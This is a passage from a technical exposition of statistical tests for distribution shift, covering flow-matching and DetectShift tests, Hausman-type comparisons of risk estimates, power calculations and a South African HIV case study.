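| Projected covariance measure | 11%, 15% | <1%, 12% | 5%, 33% | 4%, >99% |
| Approximate kernel test of conditional independence | 17%, 24% | 5%, 61% | 14%, 51% | 4%, 96% |
| Hu and Lei's test | 1%, 7% | 3%, 69% | 6%, 56% | 6%, >99% |
| Kernel two-sample test, reweighted | 9%, 12% | 7%, 9% | 7%, 27% | 6%, 100% |
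| Classifier two-sample test, reweighted | 5%, 7% | 2%, 9% | 22%, 39% | 6%, 99% |
| Kernel smoothing | 6%, 11% | 6%, 49% | 5%, 43% | 8%, 100% |

With 200 cases and a large difference in features, no test rejected much more often when the conditional distributions differed than when they were the same. The reweighted kernel and classifier tests still had almost no power at that feature difference with 2,000 cases. The mean squared weight in this setting is e⁴, or about 55, so by Pournaderi's approximation 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 18 unweighted ones.

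Some of the tests also rejected covariate shift too often when it was true. With 200 cases and a small difference in features, for example, the reweighted classifier test wrongly rejected it 22% of the time, so the test's power of 39% in that setting is misleading. The approximate kernel test of conditional independence rejected too often at small sample sizes in every scenario the researchers tried.

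No test was best in every scenario. The generalised covariance measure lost power in a scenario where the outcome was very noisy and both its spread and its relation to one feature changed. The reweighted kernel and classifier tests did better there than Hu and Lei's test, which also requires an estimate of the ratio between the conditional distributions.

The method used to estimate the density ratio also affects the tests' false rejection rates. Lee and colleagues sampled from a dataset of 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features. When they estimated the ratio with linear logistic regression, several of the reweighting tests, especially the classifier tests, rejected a true null hypothesis too often. A more flexible kernel logistic regression brought the false rejection rates much closer to 5%. An analyst with real data cannot run this check directly, because it requires knowing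 that the null hypothesis is true.

### A test based on flow matching

*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) uses flow matching instead of reweighting or smoothing. This technique, used to generate images and other data, trains a model to move random noise so that it ends up distributed like real data.

One way to compare P(Y | X) in two populations is to pair the outcome Y of each patient with a random number Z₀ and imagine a point moving in a straight line from Z₀ at time 0 to Y at time 1. At time t, the point is at (1 − t)Z₀ + tY, and its velocity is Y − Z₀. A regression model estimates the average velocity for each time, position and set of features X. Zhu and Zhao prove that, under regularity conditions, two populations have the same P(Y | X) exactly when they have the same average velocities.

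The test then resembles the generalised covariance measure. One model predicts the velocity from the pooled data, another predicts population membership from the same inputs, and the analyst multiplies the two prediction errors. The test checks whether these products average zero at every combination of inputs, not just overall. It can therefore detect a change in spread as well as a change in the mean. In large samples, its size is at most 5% if both models become accurate and the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n.

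Zhu and Zhao ran each simulation 500 times, with 2,000 cases from each population. They compared their test with a version of Hu and Lei's that uses linear logistic regression, and with a test by Gao and colleagues that generates artificial outcomes with a diffusion model. The table gives the rejection rates for a single outcome.

| Change in P(Y given X) | Features | Flow matching | Hu and Lei's test | Diffusion test |
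|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first model) | 5 | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| None (first model) | 100 | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Mean up by 0.2 standard deviations | 5 | 65% | 45% | 12% |
| Mean up by 0.2 standard deviations | 100 | 62% | 32% | 3% |
| None (second model) | 5 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| None (second model) | 100 | 6% | 47% | 7% |
| Standard deviation doubled | 5 | 100% | 6% | 55% |
| Standard deviation doubled | 100 | 58% | 48% | 51% |

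Flow matching was the most powerful method for changes in the mean, but not always for changes in spread. With 100 features and three outcomes, the diffusion test detected every doubling of the standard deviation, while flow matching detected 57%.

In the second model with 100 features, Hu and Lei's test rejected a true null hypothesis 47% of the time, so its 48% rejection rate when the spread doubled is not evidence of power. The test probably rejected the true null so often because the populations barely overlap. Every feature differs between them by 0.4 standard deviations, which over 100 features gives a mean squared weight of e¹⁶, or nearly nine million.

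The researchers also applied their test to 1,054 participants in an HIV trial, with more than 500 in each treatment group. They asked whether immune-cell counts after about 20 weeks differed between the two treatments, given each person's earlier counts, age and weight. The p-value was 0.002, which is evidence that the treatments led to different outcomes for similar patients. None of these results shows how the method would perform with only 50 labelled target cases, which would be needed both to train the two models and to run the test.

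### DetectShift

An analyst who does not know which shift condition to assume may want to test several at once. Maia Polo and colleagues built the DetectShift framework for this purpose. It measures each change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the sizes of the changes are comparable.

The procedure starts by mixing the source and target cases and splitting them into a training set and a test set. Classifiers learn from the training set to tell source from target, using the features, the labels or both. Their predicted probabilities give estimates of the density ratios, and the average log ratio over the target test cases estimates the divergence. This works directly for P(X, Y), P(X) and P(Y). The conditional terms come from the decomposition introduced earlier, by subtraction:

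KL(Y | X) = KL(X, Y) − KL(X)

KL(X | Y) = KL(X, Y) − KL(Y)

In the label shift column of the table of four targets, the joint divergence is 0.193. The change in P(X) contributes 0.066 of this, and the change in P(Y | X) contributes the other 0.13 or so. The same total can also be split between P(Y), which contributes all 0.193, and P(X | Y), which contributes nothing, as label shift requires.

Each null hypothesis needs its own way of generating comparison data for the p-value:

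| Part tested | How the comparison data are made | Guarantee for a test at level α |
|---|---|---|
| P(X, Y), P(X) or P(Y) | Shuffle membership among all test cases | Size at most α |
| P(X given Y), discrete labels | Shuffle membership within each class | Size at most α |
| P(Y given X) | Replace target labels with random draws from an estimate of P(Y given X) | Size at most α plus an error term |

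The error term in the last row is the average total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of all the target test labels together. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose every target patient has an 80% chance of illness and the estimate is 78%. For six patients, the distance is about 5%, so the test's size is guaranteed to be at most 10%. The distance grows to about 14% for 50 patients and 42% for 500, so the guarantee becomes nearly worthless unless the estimate improves as the sample grows. The actual size may be much smaller than these upper limits. In the striped populations, the true chance is always 0 or 100% but any practical estimate would be somewhere in between, so the limit would be uninformative, consistent with the hardness theorem.

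Maia Polo and colleagues also suggest a way to use unlabelled target records when labels are scarce. The analyst trains a classifier on the features alone to distinguish the populations, then uses its output as a one-number summary of the features when training the classifier that also uses labels. The size guarantees still hold, because they apply to any statistic learned from the training data, but a poor summary can reduce power.

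The researchers first used artificial data with 2,500 training and 2,500 test cases from each population, and ran 100 simulations for each combination of shifts. The tests rejected about 5% of the time when there was no shift, and their power rose towards 100% as the shifts grew. A change in P(X) alone did not make the test of P(Y | X) reject more often, and a change in P(Y) alone did not affect the test of P(X | Y).

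They then compared DetectShift with other methods, using training and test sets of 500 cases. DetectShift had about the same power as standard tests for detecting changes in the features or the labels, and clearly more power for detecting changes in either conditional distribution. However, for the test of P(Y | X) they supplied the true source distribution instead of estimating it. This made the comparison between statistics fair, but an analyst with real data would have to estimate the distribution, so the results leave out one of the main sources of error.

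The experiments on real data used larger samples. In the experiment with unevenly divided photographs and product reviews, each dataset had 30,000 cases, a tenth of them reserved for testing. DetectShift detected a change in P(Y | X) that the competing tests missed. The experiment with handwritten digits used 3,100 images per dataset, with only about 310 reserved for testing, so its failure to find a change in P(Y | X) is weak evidence for covariate shift.

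The researchers also analysed Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, sampling 20,000 people a month. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The distribution of the features and P(X | Y) both drifted steadily from where they started. From February 2020, changes in P(Y) and P(Y | X) made up a larger share of the total shift. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that longer payment periods, lower interest rates and other help from lenders during the pandemic may have changed who fell behind. A lender who had corrected only for the change in features would have missed the change in P(Y | X).

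### The weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov diagnostic

An analyst can avoid comparing whole conditional distributions by testing one consequence of covariate shift. Pournaderi's diagnostic uses a single score for each labelled case, such as the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the true outcome. If covariate shift holds and the density ratio is correct, the reweighted source scores and the plain target scores have the same distribution in large samples. The statistic is based on the largest gap between the two, as in the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

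T = √(nm/(n + m)) × the largest gap between the cumulative distributions

Here n is the number of source cases and m is the number of labelled target cases. The usual critical values do not apply because the distribution of T depends on the weights. Pournaderi instead obtains critical values with a bootstrap, which approximates the chance variation in T by giving the observed cases random multipliers. The theory requires the mean squared weight to be finite.

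A rejection means that P(Y | X) differs, the density ratio is wrong, or both. A non-rejection supports neither assumption, because some changes in P(Y | X) do not affect the score. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and the score is the absolute error. If every prediction is two days too short in the source and two days too long in the target, the score is two days in both populations. The diagnostic would not detect the change, although patients with the same features stay four days less in the target.

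When the target sample is smaller than the source sample, power depends mainly on the target sample's size. With 50 target cases, the factor that multiplies the gap is 6.9 for 1,000 source cases and 7.05 for 10,000, and it cannot exceed √50 = 7.07 however large the source sample is. Labelling 50 more target cases would raise the factor to 9.5, even with 1,000 source cases. Even if the source distribution were known exactly, a continuous score would need a gap of about 19 percentage points to reach significance with 50 target cases, and about 6 points with 500.

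The score can also be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The largest gap is then the difference between two estimates of the model's error rate in the target population, one from the reweighted source cases and one from the labelled target cases.

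## Testing a shift condition by comparing two risk estimates

An analyst who only wants to know the model's error rate in the target population can compare two estimates of that rate. The target-only estimate uses just the labelled target cases, so it is valid whether or not a shift condition holds. The borrowing estimate adds the source cases, which makes it more precise, but it may be biased if the shift condition is false. A gap between the two that is too large to be due to chance is evidence that the borrowing estimate is biased, and therefore that the shift condition is false.

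Econometricians call this a Hausman test, after Jerry Hausman, who set out the general method in *Specification Tests in Econometrics* (1978). Like other specification tests, it checks whether an assumption behind an estimate is compatible with the data. Hausman's working paper of the same title (1976) applied it to the wages of 629 male high-school graduates over six years. One method compares each man only with himself in other years, so permanent differences between men cannot bias it. A more precise method also compares the men with each other, but it is valid only if those differences are unrelated to the explanatory variables, such as unemployment in the previous year.

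The more precise method estimated that unemployment lowered a man's later wage by 2.7%, and the safer method estimated 0.4%. Each estimate had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. But the two estimates came from the same men and tended to err in the same direction, so the standard error of their difference was only 0.7 points. The difference was 2.3 points, more than three times its standard error. A joint test of all ten effects firmly rejected the assumption behind the more precise method.

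### Two estimates of one error rate

Suppose a new clinic adopts the earlier rule that a patient with a fever is ill. Its analyst has diagnoses for 50 patients and the records of the 1,000 patients at the source clinic.

| | Source patients | Rule wrong | Target patients | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 240 | 80 | 18 | 9 |
| No fever | 760 | 40 | 32 | 2 |

The target-only estimate is the share of mistakes among the 50 target patients, 11/50 = 22%. Its standard error, SE1, is 0.059.

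If covariate shift holds, the rule is wrong equally often for feverish patients in both clinics, and equally often for patients without a fever. The analyst can therefore pool the clinics within each group, which gives error rates of 89/258 = 34.5% with a fever and 42/792 = 5.3% without. The share of patients with a fever may differ between the clinics, so it has to come from the target, where it is 36%. The borrowing estimate is

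0.36 × 34.5% + 0.64 × 5.3% = 15.8%

Its standard error, SE2, is 0.023. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how common fever is in the target, which the analyst estimates from only 50 patients.

Concept shift in the features allows the opposite kind of borrowing. Fever is now equally common in both clinics, so its frequency can come from all 1,050 patients, of whom 24.6% have a fever. The error rates within each group have to come from the target alone, where they are 50% and 6.25%:

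0.246 × 50% + 0.754 × 6.25% = 17.0%

This estimate has a standard error of 0.051, only slightly below that of the target-only estimate, because all the information about mistakes still comes from the 50 target patients.

With many features, the analyst cannot simply divide patients into groups. Qiu and colleagues use machine learning to estimate the average loss for given features. Let L(X) be that average in the two populations together, and let g(X) be the share of cases with features X that come from the target. Under covariate shift, the borrowing estimate is

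(1/m) × [sum of L(X) over target cases + sum of g(X) · (loss − L(X)) over all cases]

The first sum applies the estimated losses to the target's mix of features. The second corrects for errors in L, giving more weight to cases that resemble those in the target. In the fever example the correction is zero, because L is just the average loss in each group. Qiu and colleagues split the data into parts and evaluate each part with models fitted to the others, so that no model is evaluated on its own training data.

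For concept shift in the features, let L₀(X) be the average loss for given features in the target alone. The borrowing estimate is then

average of L₀(X) over all cases + average of (loss − L₀(X)) over target cases

Exchanging X and Y in these formulas gives the estimates for label shift and for concept shift in the labels.

How much precision an analyst gains depends on why the loss varies. Covariate shift helps most when the loss varies a lot among cases with the same features, because the analyst can use the source data to average out that variation. Concept shift in the features helps most when the features largely determine the loss, since the analyst can estimate from the source data how common high-loss cases are.

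The estimates also differ in how accurate their machine-learned parts must be. Under covariate shift, the borrowing estimate approaches the true risk as the samples grow if either L or g is accurate, but its standard error is reliable only if both are accurate enough. Under concept shift in the features, the estimate is valid even if L₀ is inaccurate, though it is then less precise. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under the usual ways of modelling the data, no estimate for covariate shift can be both this robust and as precise as possible.

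### Why the variances subtract

The test statistic divides the gap between the two estimates by the standard error of that gap:

z = (borrowing − target-only) / √(SE1² − SE2²)

If the shift condition is true and the samples are large, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution. In the fever example, covariate shift gives z = (0.158 − 0.220)/0.054 = −1.15, with a p-value of 0.25. Concept shift in the features gives z = −1.7, with a p-value of 0.09. The test rejects neither condition at the 5% level.

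The denominator has a minus sign, although the variances would be added if the two estimates were independent. They are not independent because they share the target data. An analyst would generally need to work out their covariance, but Hausman showed that this is unnecessary if the borrowing estimate is efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimate has a lower variance when the condition holds.

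The proof is by contradiction. Let B be the borrowing estimate, T the target-only estimate, and D = T − B. If the condition is true, B and T are both centred on the true risk, so D averages zero. For any number r, the estimate B + rD is then also centred on the true risk, and its variance is

Var(B) + 2r · Cov(B, D) + r² · Var(D)

Suppose B and D were correlated. The analyst could choose a small r with the opposite sign to their covariance. The middle term would be negative and, for small enough r, larger than the last term, so B + rD would have a lower variance than B. That is impossible if B is efficient, so B and D must be uncorrelated. Since T = B + D, it follows that Var(T) = Var(B) + Var(D), and therefore

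Var(D) = Var(T) − Var(B) = SE1² − SE2²

The formula is easy to check by hand when the two estimates are an average over 50 target cases and a pooled average over those 50 and 150 source cases. If every case has variance 1 and the populations are identical, the formula gives the gap between the two averages a variance of 1/50 − 1/200 = 0.015. That gap is three quarters of the gap between the target average and the source average, so calculating its variance directly gives 0.75² × (1/50 + 1/150), which is also 0.015.

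### The hypothesis that the test examines

In the fever example, the gap under covariate shift is a weighted average of the differences in error rate between the target patients and the pooled patients:

0.36 × (50% − 34.5%) + 0.64 × (6.25% − 5.3%) = 6.2 percentage points

Differences with opposite signs can therefore cancel out. In the earlier source population, half the people have a symptom, and 80% of those with it and 20% of those without it are sick. The rule that predicts illness only for people with the symptom is wrong for 20% of each group. Suppose the symptom is equally common in the target, but only 70% of those with it and 10% of those without it are sick. Covariate shift does not hold, since the chance of illness has fallen in both groups. The rule is now wrong for 30% of people with the symptom and 10% of those without it, which still averages 20%. The borrowing estimate is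 therefore correct, and the test is no more likely to reject than if covariate shift held.

Qiu and colleagues therefore describe the null hypothesis as the claim that the borrowing estimate is consistent for this one risk. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows, and here its error must also shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n. This null hypothesis is weaker than the shift condition, which concerns every outcome at every feature value. Davidson and MacKinnon (1987), in *Testing for Consistency Using Artificial Regressions*, similarly treat Hausman's tests as checks on whether an estimate is consistent.

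The weaker claim is enough for an analyst who only needs the error rate, but it does not justify using the source data for anything else. In the symptom example, disease prevalence has fallen from 50% to 40%. A rule that calls everyone healthy is now wrong for 40% of people, but the borrowing estimate of its error rate would be close to 50%. A test based on this rule's loss could detect the change, which a test based on the other rule's loss would miss.

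Qiu and colleagues describe another case, which they call somewhat contrived, where the test fails because the average loss for given features stays the same while its spread changes. For example, a model that predicts the length of hospital stays might be wrong by two days for every patient in the source, but exactly right for half of the patients in the target and wrong by four days for the other half. The average error is two days in both, so the test cannot detect the change. Pournaderi's diagnostic could, because it compares the whole distribution of the errors.

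Hausman-type tests of other assumptions have the same weakness. *Repairing Locally Misspecified GMM* (2026), a paper on fitting economic models whose assumptions are slightly wrong, describes the family of violations covered by its Hausman-type test as "rather narrow" and therefore adds another test. *Generalized projection tests for function-valued parameters* (2026) proposes a broader test of whether two data sources have the same average outcome at every feature value. Tests of the full conditional distribution are broader still.

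The test can also reject when the shift condition is true. In the striped populations used to explain the hardness theorem, covariate shift holds, but the temperature stripes are too narrow for any practical model to learn. A smooth model fitted mainly to source patients would put the target's prevalence near 80% when it is 50%, and with enough labelled target cases the test would reject. This would be a false rejection of covariate shift, but it would correctly show that the borrowing estimate is badly wrong. The test can therefore be useful in practice despite the theorem, but a rejection may be due to inaccurate models of L and g instead of a change in P(Y | X).

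### When the populations do not overlap

Concept shift in the features requires both populations to contain the same kinds of case. If the source contains cases unlike any in the target, the condition is false. The borrowing estimate may then depend on guesses about L₀ for those cases, because the analyst learns L₀ from target cases but averages it over source cases too.

Suppose the target patients are aged 40 to 80, and a model's error rate rises steadily from 10% at 40 to 20% at 80. With ages evenly spread, the risk is 15%. Suppose also that half the patients in the combined data are source patients aged 20 to 40, and the rest have the same ages as the target. A straight line fitted to the target data would reach 5% at age 20, which gives a borrowing estimate of about 11%. A decision tree might assign everyone under 40 the 10% rate of the youngest target patients, which gives 12.5%. A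 flexible curve could give almost any estimate. All three may fit the target data equally well, so the test result depends partly on which fit the analyst chose.

More data may not solve this problem. Qiu and colleagues show that the borrowing estimate can fail to converge as the sample grows if the fitted model behaves erratically outside the target's range. Extreme predictions or numerical errors may alert the analyst to the mismatch, but comparing the two feature distributions directly is more reliable.

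The formula for covariate shift avoids this extrapolation. For source cases of a kind that never occurs in the target, g(X) is zero, so they get zero weight. For target cases of a kind that never occurs in the source, g(X) is 1, and the borrowing estimate relies on the target's own outcomes. Those target cases contribute the same amount to both estimates, so they provide no evidence about covariate shift.

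### Simulations in which the conditions fail

Qiu and colleagues simulated what happens to the borrowing estimates when the shift conditions are false. The model under evaluation predicted a numerical outcome from three features, and the risk was its mean squared error. Each dataset had 500, 1,000 or 2,000 cases. About a tenth came from the target, so the smallest datasets had about 50 labelled target cases. They generated 200 datasets for each setting.

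To violate the condition of concept shift in the features, they made membership of the target depend on the features in a complicated way. The borrowing estimate still showed little visible bias, and they suggest that it may be robust to moderate violations. The simulation's design probably helped. Averaged over all cases, the model's mean squared error is about 1.6, but 1.0 of that is random noise whose size doesn't depend on the features, so changing the mix of features can affect only the remaining 0.6.

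To violate covariate shift, the researchers generated source and target outcomes with different formulas, and the borrowing estimate was substantially biased. The violation was so large that borrowing source outcomes was bound to give a misleading estimate. Excluding noise, the model's mean squared error over all the simulated features is about 0.6 under the target's formula and 23 under the source's.

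The two violations differ too much in size for these results to show that wrongly assuming concept shift is generally safer than wrongly assuming covariate shift. The simulations measured the accuracy of the estimates, not how often the specification test rejected.

### The South African HIV study

The HIV data introduced at the start provide a real-world test of all four conditions. They come from urban and rural communities (the source) and peri-urban communities (the target) in KwaZulu-Natal. The two community features were how common HIV was and how many people received antiretroviral treatment. Treatment coverage in the target communities was below 15%. Qiu and colleagues grouped every feature into categories and treated missing values as a separate category.

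To borrow data from the source population, they combined the 50 labelled people from the target with the half of the source population that they had not used to train the model. They used the other 1,368 target members as the validation sample and estimated an error rate of 24% (22% to 26%) from it.

| Condition assumed | Estimated error rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
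|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (target-only) | 0.24 | 0.060 | 0.12 to 0.36 | – |
| Concept shift in the features | 0.26 | 0.057 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Concept shift in the labels | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Covariate shift | 0.19 | 0.026 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Label shift | 0.23 | 0.059 | 0.11 to 0.34 | 0.42 |

The test rejects only concept shift in the labels, which requires HIV infection to be equally common in both populations. Its statistic is (0.10 − 0.24)/√(0.060² − 0.010²) = −2.4. The validation sample confirms that the borrowing estimate under this condition is badly wrong. That estimate also has the smallest standard error, so an analyst who chose the condition with the most precise estimate would have picked the worst of the four.

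A larger gap does not always have a smaller p-value. Concept shift in the features moves the estimate by two percentage points and has a p-value of 0.29, while covariate shift moves it by five points and has a p-value of 0.41. Under concept shift in the features, the borrowing estimate relies so heavily on the 50 target members that it should hardly differ from the target-only estimate, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 under covariate shift.

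The label shift result may be almost no evidence about whether label shift holds. HIV infection was uncommon enough that the model may have classified nearly everyone as uninfected. Consistent with this, in a separate comparison it made the same predictions as a simple logistic regression for all 50 target members. If the model did classify nearly everyone as uninfected, it was wrong about nearly everyone who became infected and right about nearly everyone else, so the label alone almost determined the loss. That would explain why assuming concept shift in the labels made the estimate so precise, while assuming label shift barely changed it. The target-only and label shift estimates would also have had to agree closely, even if the features of infected people differed greatly between the populations.

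Qiu and colleagues judged how plausible the conditions were before considering the p-values. They doubted both concept shift conditions because the two populations were not random draws from a common one, and label shift because the features come before infection and probably help cause it. They considered covariate shift the most plausible, since the features might predict infection reasonably well. They warn that the test may have little power, so the three non-rejections are not strong evidence for the conditions.

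The validation sample gives covariate shift only qualified support. The confidence interval for the borrowing estimate of 19% includes 24%, but the estimate lies below the validation interval. Using the rounded figures, it is about 1.8 standard errors below the validation estimate, a gap that could be due to chance or a modest bias.

### Checks on partly artificial data

Qiu and colleagues also altered the HIV data so that each condition was true by construction. For concept shift in the features, they assigned people to the two populations at random and hid the source outcomes. For concept shift in the labels, they hid the source features instead. For covariate shift, they drew population membership and infection independently, given each person's features. For label shift, they drew membership and features independently, given whether the person was infected.

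| Condition made true | Validation estimate | Target-only (standard error) | Borrowing (standard error) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift in the features | 0.10 | 0.06 (0.034) | 0.06 (0.033) | above 0.99 |
| Concept shift in the labels | 0.10 | 0.12 (0.046) | 0.14 (0.035) | 0.53 |
| Covariate shift | 0.22 | 0.20 (0.057) | 0.23 (0.030) | 0.51 |
| Label shift | 0.27 | 0.20 (0.057) | 0.21 (0.056) | 0.07 |

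The test rejected none of the four conditions at the 5% level, which is correct because all four held. But the researchers report only one dataset per condition, too few to estimate how often the test rejects wrongly. A test that wrongly rejected 20% of the time would still have a 41% chance of rejecting none of the four.

The gains in precision resembled those in the real data. Borrowing shortened the confidence interval by about half under covariate shift and by more than 20% under concept shift in the labels, but hardly at all under the other two conditions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that borrowing helped so little under concept shift in the features because 50 labelled people are too few to learn how the loss depends on several features.

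### When the two standard errors are too close

The label shift check produced a p-value of 0.07 from risk estimates that differ by about one percentage point. The denominator of the test statistic is the standard error of this gap, which is very sensitive to small errors in the estimates' own standard errors, SE1 and SE2, when those are nearly equal. The published values of 0.057 and 0.056 give a standard error of 0.011 for the gap, but the unrounded values could give anything from zero to 0.015.

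The formula can even fail to give a value. The comparison of the HIV model with a logistic regression estimated the difference between their error rates. Their predictions agreed for all 50 target members, so the target-only estimate and its standard error were both zero. The borrowing estimate under covariate shift was −0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.4. SE1² − SE2² is then negative and has no real square root. The target-only standard error was misleadingly small because the two models were not identical, and the 50 people happened to include nobody on whom they disagreed.

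The subtraction is also invalid if the borrowing estimate is not efficient, for example because its underlying machine-learning models are inaccurate. *The Hausman Test, and Some Alternatives, with Heteroskedastic Data* (2012) discusses this problem for ordinary regression, which is no longer efficient when some observations are noisier than others. One remedy is to estimate the variance of the gap directly. Qiu and colleagues suggest doing this by calculating each case's contribution to the gap and measuring how widely the contributions vary. *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables* (2026) similarly estimates the covariance between two estimates instead of relying on efficiency. A variance calculated from the contributions cannot be negative, but it may still be inaccurate with 50 labelled cases.

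## Why failing to reject is weak evidence when the target sample is small

In the HIV study, the comparison of risk estimates did not reject covariate shift (p = 0.41, with 50 labelled target cases). This is weak evidence that covariate shift holds, because the test had a low probability of rejecting even if the borrowing estimate had been wrong by an amount that matters. An analyst can calculate that probability from the two standard errors.

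### The bias at which borrowing stops paying

Let b be the bias of the borrowing estimate, which is the difference between its average over many samples and the true risk. If the shift condition holds, b is zero in large samples. The target-only estimate is unbiased whether or not the condition holds, so the gap between the two estimates averages b. The standard error of the gap is √(SE1² − SE2²), by Hausman's result. Dividing one by the other expresses the bias in the units of the test:

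k = b / √(SE1² − SE2²)

The test statistic z is then roughly normal with mean k and standard deviation 1. (This is an approximation for modest violations, because the formula for the standard error is derived for the case where the condition holds.) A two-sided 5% test rejects when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so

power = Φ(k − 1.96) + Φ(−k − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The power is 5% at k = 0 and 80% at k = 2.8.

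How large a bias matters depends on what the analyst would use instead. The usual yardstick is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) uses it to compare combined estimates with the unbiased estimate alone, the natural choice for a cautious analyst. By this measure, borrowing beats the target-only estimate when

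b² + SE2² < SE1²

Subtracting SE2² from both sides gives b² < SE1² − SE2², which is the same as |k| < 1. The break-even bias is therefore √(SE1² − SE2²), the same quantity that divides the gap in the test statistic.

At k = 1, the bias is just large enough to cancel the benefit of borrowing. The power there is Φ(−0.96) + Φ(−2.96), or about 17%, so the test fails to detect the bias about five times in six.

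This result does not depend on the sample size. The break-even bias shrinks with the standard errors, so an analyst with 5,000 labelled cases is as likely to miss a break-even bias as an analyst with 50. But if both standard errors shrink by the same factor, the bias missed with 5,000 cases is ten times smaller. With 50 cases, the break-even bias can be several percentage points, and the test usually misses errors that a clinic would care about.

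Adjusting the test does not help much. An analyst who knows the direction of any bias can use a one-sided test, which has 26% power at the break-even point. Testing at the 20% level instead of the 5% level raises the two-sided test's power to 40%, but the test then rejects a true condition one time in five.

Such tests do not show which estimate to use, as economists pointed out in the 1970s. In regression, a restriction such as setting a coefficient to zero makes the other estimates more precise, but biases them if the restriction is false. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, objected that the standard test ignores this trade-off between bias and variance, and proposed testing whether the restricted estimate has the smaller average squared error. Goodnight and Wallace (1972), in *Operational Techniques and Tables for Making Weak MSE Tests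 for Restrictions*, supplied critical values.

For a single restriction and a large sample, the null hypothesis becomes |k| ≤ 1, and a 5% test rejects it only when |z| exceeds about 2.65. This null hypothesis is more relevant, but the test rejects even less often. It would have rejected none of the four conditions in the HIV study. Even for concept shift in the labels, z was only about −2.4, although the borrowing estimate for that condition was 14 percentage points too low.

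### Power in the HIV study

For covariate shift in the HIV study, SE1 was 0.060 and SE2 was 0.026, so the break-even bias is √(0.060² − 0.026²) = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. The table shows how the borrowing estimate and the test would perform at different biases. The figures are approximate because the published standard errors are rounded. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and for the target-only estimate it is 6.0 points at every bias. Coverage is how often the borrowing estimate's 95% confidence interval contains the true risk.

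| Bias (percentage points) | k | Typical error (points) | Coverage | Power of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 95% | 5% |
| 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 82% | 8% |
| 5.4 | 1 | 6.0 | 45% | 17% |
| 8.1 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 12% | 32% |
| 10.8 | 2 | 11.1 | 1% | 52% |
| 15.1 | 2.8 | 15.4 | under 1% | 80% |

The test reaches 80% power only when the bias is at least about 15 points. With a true error rate of 24%, a 15-point bias would make the borrowing estimate average 9% or 39%. With a bias of 11 points, the borrowing estimate is nearly twice as inaccurate as an estimate from the 50 target cases alone, yet the test fails to detect the bias about half the time.

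Bias from borrowing makes the confidence interval unreliable before it makes the estimate less accurate than the target-only one. At the break-even point, where the two estimates have the same typical error, the borrowing estimate has a bias of 5.4 points, but its interval extends only 5.1 points each way. That interval contains the truth 45% of the time, compared with about 95% for the wide target-only interval. Even a bias of 1.7 points reduces the borrowing interval's coverage to 90%, and the test would detect that bias only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it rejects a true condition.

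More labelled target cases would help, but would also remove much of the reason to borrow. Detecting a bias of 5 points with 80% power requires the standard error of the gap to fall from 0.054 to 0.05/2.8 = 0.018. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this takes about 9.2 times as many cases, or 460 instead of 50. This assumes that the ratio of SE2 to SE1 stays the same, which generally requires more source cases too. With 460 labelled target cases, SE1 is 0.02, and the target-only interval extends only about four points each way.

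The danger also depends on how much assuming the condition could reduce the standard error. The next table leaves out label shift because its standard errors, 0.060 and 0.059, are too close to give a usable answer after rounding.

| Condition assumed | Break-even bias (points) | Bias for 80% power (points) | Coverage at the break-even bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift in the features | 1.9 | 5.2 | 94% |
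| Covariate shift | 5.4 | 15.1 | 45% |
| Concept shift in the labels | 5.9 | 16.6 | under 1% |

The estimate and its interval hardly change when we assume concept shift in the features, so wrongly failing to reject that assumption does little harm. Undetected bias damages the interval most when we assume the conditions that shorten it most.

These figures apply only to the comparison of risk estimates, and other tests may have more power. Concept shift in the features is the clearest case, because an analyst can compare the features of all 1,418 target members without knowing any outcomes. Every test of covariate shift, however, needs target labels.

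In simulations by Hu and Lei, the power of a test of the whole conditional distribution depended heavily on the number of labels. In their simplest scenario, the features differed between the populations, and outcomes for the same features were higher in one population by half a standard deviation of the noise. With 200 labelled target cases, the test used 162 to train its classifiers and 38 for the comparison. A linear classifier, which suited the data, gave 32% power when the test compared each target case with 5 source cases and 75% when it used 50. A more flexible quadratic classifier gave 15% to 31%. With 5,000 target cases, the test detected the change every time with either classifier.

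Larger samples do not help if the method cannot represent the change. In another scenario, the outcome's average for given features stayed the same, but the noise variance fell to a quarter of its source value. With 1,000 target cases, the test with a linear classifier rejected between 1% and 5% of the time, about as often as if nothing had changed. With a quadratic classifier, the test detected the same change at least 89% of the time.

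### Non-rejections that contradict one another

The HIV analysis did not reject concept shift in the features, covariate shift or label shift, but accepting all three would contradict another of its results. Concept shift in the features and covariate shift can both hold only if the two populations are identical, which would make HIV infection equally common in both. The same analysis rejected equal infection rates, the condition for concept shift in the labels, with a p-value of 0.02.

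Dropping one of the three conditions does not resolve the problem. Covariate shift and label shift can both hold despite a real change only if some combinations of features and label are impossible, but age, marital status and the other features in the study do not determine who becomes infected. Label shift and concept shift in the features are also incompatible here, because under label shift a change in the infection rate also changes the frequency of any feature that is more common among infected people.

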